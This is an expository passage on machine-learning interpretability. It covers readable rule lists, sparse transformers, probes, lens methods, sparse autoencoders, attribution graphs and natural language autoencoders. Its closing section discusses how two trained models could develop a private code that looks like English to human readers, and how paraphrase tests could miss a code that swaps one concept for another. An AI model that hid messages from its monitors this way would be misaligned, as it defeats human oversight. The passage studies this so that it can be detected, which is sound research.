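On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false alarms. But COMPAS needs a long form, and if clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake among its 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Judges may also not know that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, which anyone could see if the formula were published. The short list treats young men differently from young women, which is also open to criticism, but a defendant's lawyer can see this and challenge it.

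The program that found this list minimises the following quantity:

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Searching all possible lists is very hard in general, though it took less than a minute for the Florida data. Rudin admits that readable models often take more computing and more expert time. Companies also have little reason to build them, because it is difficult to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least requiring companies that sell black boxes to report how well a readable model performs.

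### Images, text and size

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of arrests. The pneumonia results fit that claim well, but images and text don't come in that form. A reader would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel, because the same pixel may show a lung in one X-ray and a shoulder in the next. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there, but maintains that developers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy. In a career spent mostly on health, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Her experience is relevant to a lender, but much less relevant to a company whose product writes software, because nobody has a rule list that can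 write software.

A large model can be hard to read even when every input has a meaning. For example, a person can follow only one path at a time through a decision tree with thousands of nodes. Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers usually measure complexity by counting rules or levels, and that none of the work they surveyed had tested how long people take to understand an explanation.

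Caruana and colleagues had this problem with their second model, which had 4,456 terms. They showed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. For the first patient, whose predicted chance of returning to hospital was 93%, those six add up to about 1.5 of the roughly 4.8 points needed to get from the baseline to 93%. The six curves are accurate, but they account for less than a third of the prediction, and the rest is spread over many smaller terms. They say that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for a given patient, which a determined doctor could read, though probably not during an appointment.

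### Language models with most of their weights removed

A language model has far too many weights for anyone to read, so some developers have tried to train models that are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily share a concept with hundreds of others.

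The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of internal parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

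One circuit, with 12 parts and nine connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position, where that signal determines the closing mark.

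Another circuit detects whether a list sits inside another list, and so needs two closing brackets, by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If that description is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists, because the average shrinks as the text grows. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens, but only 0.02 over 100. When the researchers gave the complete model long lists, it did start to leave off the second bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence than the size of the circuit, because the description correctly predicted a failure on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

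Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. As a possible way to avoid needing so much computing, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating the change made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test of this kind had a weaker effect.

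OpenAI published the models, so others can check these results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined one of them and a sparse model trained on simple stories, one weight at a time. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an explanation that held up on its own, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models used for comparison.

### Language models with built-in concepts

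Guide Labs, a start-up, works at a much larger scale and makes only part of the model readable. It introduced an eight-billion-parameter model in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) and gave the details in Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company first used an automated system to label its training text with about 33,000 concepts, such as "sports" or "sarcasm". Just before the model's last table, it added a module that splits the activation h into three parts:

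h = (labelled concepts) + (discovered concepts) + (remainder)

Each concept has its own vector, and the module sets how strongly to apply it. The model forms about 100,000 discovered concepts during training, without labels. The last table only multiplies and adds, so the final step is an additive model in which the score for any token is the sum of one contribution per concept plus a remainder. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, concepts such as investing, risk, and speculative trading contributed most to part of the answer.

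The performance figures come from Guide Labs itself. The company reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. It also reports that the concept module's overhead stayed small and fixed as models grew over a thousandfold range of computing. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), a post that the company's chief executive updated in March 2026, claims that suppressing the relevant concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29% without retraining. Guide Labs has released the weights, so outsiders can test this.

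A pseudonymous LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look readable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions. The post offers no experiment, and its objection is only partly right, since a concept with a large contribution does change the token's score. But the three parts would add up to h even if every label were wrong, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave out. How useful the explanation is depends on how much of each score goes through the labelled concepts and whether the labels are accurate. Guide Labs measures both, and acknowledges that a concept labelled "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender.

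The company doesn't claim that the whole model is understandable. A doctor can check the patient's age used in the pneumonia model against their records, but in Steerling-8B an ordinary transformer with billions of weights computes how strongly "risk" applies. Finding out how it did so means reading a network that nobody designed to be readable.

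## Reading a trained network's activations

Researchers have four main families of methods for reading a network that nobody designed to be readable: probes, vocabulary readouts, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. A vocabulary readout turns an activation into a ranked list of words, and a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features from a large learned dictionary. (Methods that describe an activation in full sentences are newer and raise separate problems.)

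### Probes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a language model registers that a request is about medicine. The developer runs the model on some requests that are about medicine and some that aren't, saves one activation for each, for example at the last token of the request, and labels it. These examples are enough to train a small classifier. A linear probe, which is the usual kind, gives an activation h the score

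score = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying the matching numbers in w and h and adding up the results. A positive score means "medical".

A real activation is long (4,096 numbers in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B), but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the activations for medical requests average (2, 1) and the others average (0, 1). One simple way to get w is to subtract one average from the other:

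- w = (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0)
- The point halfway between the averages is (1, 1). It should score zero, so b = −(2×1 + 0×1) = −2.
- A new activation of (1.5, 3) then scores 2×1.5 + 0×3 − 2 = 1.

The probe classifies the new request as medical. The second number, 3, has no effect despite its size, because its average is the same in both groups. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the general form as g(Wh + b), where g converts the score into a prediction. If g is the logistic function, a score of 1 becomes a probability of 73%, but that percentage is meaningful only if the developer has fitted w and b to produce accurate probabilities.

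Alain and Bengio called these classifiers "probes". According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the two researchers trained the probes separately from the network, so the probes did not affect what the network learned, and compared layers to see where a property became easy to read.

A linear probe can fail even when the activations contain the information. Suppose instead that medical requests produce (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and other requests produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so subtracting the averages gives w = (0, 0), and no other choice of w and b separates the groups either. Yet the rule "medical if the two numbers have the same sign" classifies every request correctly. The survey describes a similar real case, in which a curved probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes.

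A more flexible probe may work out the property by itself from clues that the model never combines. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a continuing debate about whether to use only simple probes for this reason. Some researchers have gone further and assumed that the model must use whatever a linear probe finds. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) is more cautious about what good accuracy implies.

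The caution is justified, since a network can carry information it never uses, like the postcode flag with a weight of 0. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probes have recovered correct answers from the residual stream even when the model made up wrong ones. The model would presumably have answered correctly if it had made full use of that information. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes a more direct test from 2021, in which researchers removed information such as parts of speech from a model's activations and measured how much worse the model did its main task. Properties that a probe could read very accurately did not always matter much to the model's performance.

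Even when the model uses a property, a probe may not show how to change it. In the original medical example, a second probe with w = (2, 0.5) and b = −2.5 gives the two group averages the same scores as the first probe, 2 and −2. But its w points in a different direction, so a developer who pushed the activation along w to make the model treat a request as medical would make a different change with each probe.

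*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B's activations to sort its failures on medical questions into three types. Trained probes got 51.2% right, and directions computed by contrasting groups of activations got 51.5%, against 34.6% for a random control. The two sets of directions were quite different, so the researchers could not use accuracy to decide which set to push activations along. Pushing activations along fixed directions did not correct the failures.

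Running a trained probe takes almost no compute, which makes probes attractive for monitoring deployed models. Their main limitation for debugging is that somebody has to suspect that a particular concept, such as medicine or postcodes, is involved before training a probe for it.

### Reading activations as words

A developer who doesn't know what to look for can use the model's own vocabulary. Normally, the model uses its last table of weights, which scores every token, only after the final layer. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same table to an activation from an earlier layer:

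logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

W_U is the last table and norm is the usual rescaling step. The tokens with the highest scores roughly describe the activation. This works well in late layers because each layer adds to the same running vector, so an activation a few layers from the end is already close to the final one. In earlier layers, the network may store the same concept in a different direction, in which case the last table gives misleading scores.

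According to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), the tuned lens of 2023 extended this idea by adding a separate correction for each layer. The developer trains each correction to make the readout match the model's final output. This is a drawback for studying the model's intermediate steps, because a correction can score well in training by skipping them and predicting the final answer.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), published in July 2026. They compute how much each number in the final layer would change if each number in the earlier activation changed slightly. A Jacobian is a table of these rates of change. The final-layer numbers can be at the same position in the text or a later one, so the table also covers words the model might say further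 on. They average the tables over many positions and 1,000 prompts to get one table, J, for each layer ℓ:

- J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t
- Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

For example, suppose an early activation is (3, 0) and the last table scores "rug" by the first number and "spider" by the second. Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "rug" 3 and "spider" 0. If the later layers typically move the first number into second place, J turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the Jacobian lens gives "rug" 0 and "spider" 3.

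Averaging matters because the effect measured on a single prompt combines what an activation usually leads the model to say with effects specific to that prompt. J therefore describes an activation's typical effect, which may differ from its effect on a particular prompt.

### The spider test

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the Jacobian lens showed it in the middle layers. Every token has its own direction under the lens. To test whether the model was using "spider", they measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. After they did this at every position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

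Across the successful trials, swapping the intermediate concept (such as the animal) took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer (such as the number) directly. The two swaps should take effect at the same depth if the "spider" direction simply contains some "8" and the "ant" direction some "6".

The researchers repeated the test on 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap moved the predicted new answer to the top in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are good results for a method with no training on the questions, but in a large minority of trials the lens direction did not control the answer. In a related experiment, swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly visible through the lens.

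The researchers also compared the lens with probes. For 90 such prompts, they averaged activations to build a probe direction for the middle step, then split it into the part that a few lens directions could account for and the remainder. The lens part explained only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. Most of the probe direction therefore had relatively little effect on the answer.

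A word can appear through the lens without affecting what the model does next. When the model read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared at similar rates whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed its choice of author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

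The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When asked to continue a passage with lines of even width, the model broke its lines at about the right column. This requires some record of the line's length, yet no numbers appeared through the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". So a word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model lacks the information or isn't using it.

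Some of these gaps come from the method's design. The lens has one direction per token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" (hidden instructions that hijack a model) shows up as two separate words, if at all. The lens also lists words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens fails there or those layers don't yet contain anything that can be put into words. They also can't make sense of some lists from later layers.

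These results come from Anthropic's tests on its own closed models, but the method needs only a model's weights and a set of prompts, so others can try it on open-weight models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives a small worked example.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary, so it isn't limited to concepts that have a one-token name. Researchers turned to it because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The probable cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

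The autoencoder is a separate, fairly simple network. A developer collects a very large number of activations from one place in the language model and trains the autoencoder to rebuild each of them from a few ingredients. In a common version:

- encoder: z = max(0, W_e h + b_e)
- decoder: ĥ = W_d z + b_d
- loss = (squared distance between h and ĥ) + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The list z has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, and there are usually many more features than numbers in h. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its entry in z. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in rebuilding h, and the second penalizes every active feature, so most entries in z end up at zero. A larger λ makes the descriptions shorter but less accurate.

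The output for one activation might be a list of a few dozen features and their strengths, such as "feature 12,408 at strength 3, feature 77 at strength 1.2". Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. Checking which output tokens the feature makes more likely also helps. A language model can do the labelling, but when Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) labelled features from a close relative of the autoencoder in *Circuit Tracing*, they generally found people's labels more reliable.

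People get labels wrong too. Ameisen and colleagues first took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", based on the text that followed wherever it was active. When they ran the model on every addition of two numbers below 100, they found that the feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Few topics can be checked this thoroughly. A label such as "harmful request" is much less certain, because nobody can list every request that a model might refuse.

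### Features that are missing, split or absorbed

The difference between h and ĥ is the reconstruction error. It may be noise or a concept the dictionary has no entry for. Someone reading only the list of active features can't tell which.

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a good dictionary, though. Suppose the language model has one direction for "US city", (1, 0), and another for "New York", (0, 1). Chicago's activation is (1, 0). New York's is (1, 1), because New York is also a US city. An autoencoder with two features could handle this in two ways:

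| | Separate features | Absorbed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 reads | first number | first number − second number |
| Feature 1 adds back | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Feature 2 reads | second number | second number |
| Feature 2 adds back | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| z for Chicago | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| z for New York | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity charge for New York | 2λ | λ |

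Both versions reconstruct both cities perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. (Developers often make the penalty depend on the length of the vector that a feature adds back. The second version's penalty is then about 1.41λ, which is still lower.) Feature 1 now means "US city other than New York". Its label would probably still be "US city", since every text that activates it mentions one. A developer who used it to find all conversations about American cities would miss those about New York, and the reconstruction error would not reveal the omission.

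*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that reconstruction stays perfect at any degree of absorption. With half absorption, for example, feature 1 activates at 0.5 on New York, and feature 2 adds (0.5, 1) to make up the difference.

*Tree SAE* (2026) describes two related problems. In feature splitting, the dictionary has entries for "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question" but none for punctuation in general. A larger dictionary makes this worse. In feature composition, the dictionary learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle", because training favors activating one feature over two. A larger dictionary may therefore reduce reconstruction error while its entries move further from the concepts a developer wants to ask about.

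Ameisen and colleagues found splitting in their own features. They wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all 12, but found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became more specialised as the dictionary grew.

### Building an attribution graph

An autoencoder describes what is in an activation, but not how earlier layers put it there or what later layers do with it. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in March 2025, are meant to trace those steps.

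They start by training a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks. An autoencoder rebuilds its own input, whereas this substitute, called a transcoder, takes what goes into a feed-forward block and predicts what comes out. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one:

- feature activations at layer ℓ: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ), where x_ℓ is the residual stream and JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero
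- predicted output of block ℓ: the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of what the active features there contribute to block ℓ

The replacement model uses these predictions in place of the real blocks. The largest one for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and its error was 21.7%.

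Small errors build up from layer to layer. The replacement for the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because it left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, but a replacement that picks a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original.

The researchers therefore make a corrected copy for each prompt they study, called the local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the real output and the predicted one. They also copy the original model's attention weights on that prompt and keep them fixed. The outputs then match perfectly on that prompt. Because the corrections produce this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

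The graph has a node for each active feature, input token, correction and likely output token. An edge shows the direct effect of one node on another:

edge = (activation of the source) × (weight from source to target)

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the edges coming into a feature sum to the value that determines whether it becomes active. For example, a "Texas" feature might have three incoming edges (the numbers are invented). A "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. A "state" feature contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A correction node contributes another 0.2 that nobody can interpret. The total is 3, two thirds of it from "Dallas".

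### Cutting the graph down to size

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs and convert the edges into each node into shares that sum to one. They multiply the shares along every path to the output and add up the paths. If "Texas" supplies 30% of the input to the answer "Austin", and "Dallas" supplies two thirds of the input to "Texas", then "Dallas" gets 20% through that path. With A as the table of shares, the total influence is

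A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where each power covers paths one step longer, and I is the table that leaves everything unchanged. Nodes with little influence on the output are then dropped.

With the standard settings, this removes about nine in ten nodes and loses around 20% of the behaviour explained, and a stricter cut loses more. Completeness here is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features instead of corrections or deleted nodes. In one graph, for a prompt that asks for an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

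Whether it matters what a small graph of a model's computation leaves out depends on the question. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the most likely next tokens, while much denser computation refines the prediction. A small graph may therefore explain why a model favoured one word while omitting most of what the model computed.

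The researchers then group similar features by hand. For the sum 36 + 59, the grouped graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one route for the last digit of the answer and another for its approximate size, which combined to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as expected if it kept the approximate size and computed the last digit from 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, it answered 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the two-route account is only approximately right.

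### How often a graph gives an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) roughly estimated that the graphs from the tool they built gave satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If a developer has one puzzling failure to investigate, a graph probably won't explain it.

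Many of the failures came from holding the attention patterns fixed. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph showed that the completion came from the earlier "Sally", which a reader could guess from the prompt, but it could not show why the model attended to that word rather than another.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added this missing part four months later. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying a vector from one with a vector from the other. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features, just as (a + b)(c + d) splits into ac + ad + bc + bd. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the score. For "Aunt Sally", one important feature on the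 word "Sally" represented the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing it from the relevant heads' scores stopped the copying, and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead.

The new graphs use autoencoder features from each layer, and effects through the feed-forward blocks no longer add up exactly, so an edge may hold only for the specific prompt analyzed. The graphs also don't automatically show why a head ignored the other positions.

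The original graphs have two further gaps. In the graph for a scrambled-spelling request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was a correction, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a missing signal can cause a failure. Haiku has "can't answer" features that switch off when it recognises a familiar name. To explain why the model made up an answer, someone would need to know why those features were inactive.

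Each graph also covers only one prompt. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studied a standard task in which a model has to work out which of two people received something. It traced the task separately for many prompts in three language models. The circuit changed systematically with how the prompt was built, so there was no single circuit for the task. A fix based on one graph might therefore miss the same failure in a differently worded request. The paper used a different tracing method, which needs no replacement model and so avoids the correction nodes.

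A replacement model can also simplify too much. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with separate transcoders for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these repeated steps, which made the graph easier to read but hid the reinforcement. For these reasons, researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis to test by intervention. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users set features to chosen values to check whether the output changes as predicted.

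The four families differ most in cost and in how much an investigator has to know beforehand:

| Method | What it can tell an investigator | What it can't | Cost | Must the question be known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether a chosen property is readable from an activation | Whether the model uses the property | Low: labelled examples and a small classifier | Yes |
| Logit lens and Jacobian lens | Which single tokens an activation tends to make the model produce | How the concepts relate, or concepts with no one-token name | Low: one multiplication per layer, plus a one-off average for the Jacobian lens | No |
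| Sparse autoencoder | Which learned features make up an activation | What the dictionary missed, or how the model uses a feature | High: training the dictionary and labelling its features | No, but someone has to find the relevant features |
| Attribution graph | Which features influenced one output, and by what route | What the corrections contain, or what happens on other prompts | Highest: training the replacement model, then studying each graph by hand | Only the prompt and the output to explain |

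## Describing activations in sentences

Word lists, features and graphs all need a person to interpret them. Another approach is to train a language model to take in an activation and describe it in ordinary sentences. These descriptions are much easier to read, but they can be fluent and still be false.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle takes an activation and a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?", and writes an answer. To train one, researchers need activations paired with questions whose answers they already know. For example, they can instruct a model to bring up a paradox about quantum mechanics, save an activation from the conversation, and ask the oracle how the assistant engages the user. They don't give the oracle the instruction, so it has to get the answer from the activation.

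In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles this way at Anthropic. They found that simple changes to a question's wording, such as replacing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. The second wording also suggests an answer, and an oracle could answer yes because the suggestion sounds plausible. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up reason about memorable brand names, which had nothing to do with the test. The researchers used a single narrow training set, which probably made both problems worse.

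An oracle also shares the main limitation of a probe, since somebody has to think of the right question first.

### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in text without needing questions or known answers. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and an independent researcher, Sviatoslav Chalnev, arrived at a closely related design at about the same time. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study, the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, which the researchers call an explanation. The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

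The target model's weights stay fixed throughout. For an activation h from one chosen layer, about two thirds of the way through the network in Anthropic's main tests, the round trip works as follows:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one position in this prompt, a rescaled copy of h replaces the vector for an ordinary token.
2. The verbalizer writes an explanation, z, one token at a time. This is usually four or five short passages, with fewer than 500 tokens in total.
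3. The reconstructor, which has only the target model's layers up to the one that produced h, processes z. It takes its own activation at the last token, multiplies it by a learned table of weights and adds a learned vector. The result is the reconstruction, ĥ.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the opening of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the line break described a playful children's verse and repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

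### Training the two models

Training doesn't work if the verbalizer and reconstructor start as exact copies of the target model. The verbalizer hasn't been trained to take an activation from the middle of a network in place of a token, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, training both models on examples. They cut off passages of text at random points and save the target model's activation at the last token. They then ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features of the passage that a language model must be representing as it predicts what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

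Opus 4.5 is given the passage but not the activation, so anything it writes in its summaries about the model's thinking is a guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with bold headings, persists through the rest of the training. An explanation may therefore describe what a model expects partly because the summaries did.

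Reinforcement learning comes next and uses no summaries. In the version for open-weight models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each into a ĥ. The smaller the squared distance between h and ĥ, the higher the reward. Training also adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same explanations. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying too far from how it wrote after the warm start. Only this penalty and the warm start keep the explanations readable, because the reward depends only on the distance between two vectors.

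### Measuring the reconstruction

The researchers scale every activation to length one and compute:

- reconstruction loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction
- fraction of variance explained (FVE) = 1 − (reconstruction loss) ÷ (average squared distance between h and the mean activation)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8).

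- Their mean is (0.2, 0.4), and each is at a squared distance of 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.8 from it.
- The reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first, an error of 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08.
- It returns (0, 1) for the second, an error of 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40.
- The loss is the average of 0.08 and 0.40, which is 0.24.
- FVE = 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Because FVE is an average, it can hide large differences between activations, such as the second error here being five times the first.

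FVE is typically about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. It rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes longer. For the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens about every activation.

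The explanations also became more informative during training. The researchers used five tests in which they could predict something the activation should contain, and scores generally rose with FVE, although some gains were small (from 83% to 86% on one test for Opus 4.6). But FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five tests.

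### False claims about the text

In the carrot example, the explanation also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives this as an example of an NLA's errors. Anyone with the prompt can catch a false claim of this kind, known as a confabulation, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch.

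Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulation by having Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims that the input text could confirm or refute, and then check them. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about specific details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, an explanation might get the dynasty right but cite a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

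When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, a claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it also appeared in explanations of earlier ones. They therefore look for recurring themes and give little weight to any single statement. Repetition isn't independent confirmation, though, because the same verbalizer, with the same tendencies, produced all ten explanations.

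Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in open-weight models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They used a language model to split each explanation into separate claims and compare them with the input text. In four NLAs released by Anthropic, between 76% and 93% of claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. One text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the singer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the passage was about somebody's real name, but gave three wrong names.

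Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs on three open models with the standard method. As FVE improved, the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted, and the share of the descriptions they took up, rose by up to 11 percentage points. This doesn't refute Anthropic's finding of a flat rate, because the models and the judge were different and Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text neither supported nor contradicted. But neither group saw false claims become rarer as reconstruction improved.

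An explanation can be informative about the text even when most of its claims lack support. A language model given only an explanation from one of the released NLAs picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) offers a reason for this combination. In the released NLA for the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, the activations mostly hold the gist of a text and few specific facts. After a correction for guessing, probes recovered about 18% of the gist but only about 6% of the specifics from a single activation. A verbalizer that has learned to write detailed passages would then have to make up many of the details.

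### Checking for private codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which the text looks like English but means something else to the reconstructor. This is plausible because in some early runs without the warm start, the verbalizer's output became garbled while FVE went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether finished explanations contained a code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points, and translating them into French. If the information lay in the exact wording or order, FVE should have dropped sharply. It dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting an explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but that also removes content. The researchers found little evidence of a code, though they think enough further training would probably produce one.

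Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar result with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A model that had not trained with the NLA rewrote the explanations of 60 conversations without changing their meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction 2.1% as far as substituting the explanation of a different conversation did, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. But about one in 20 rewrites moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in their wording showed which ones would.

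A paraphrase test could miss a code in which one concept stands for another. Suppose the verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever a story contains a key, and the reconstructor learns to treat "mirror" as "key". A good paraphrase or French translation would still mention a mirror, so the code would survive.

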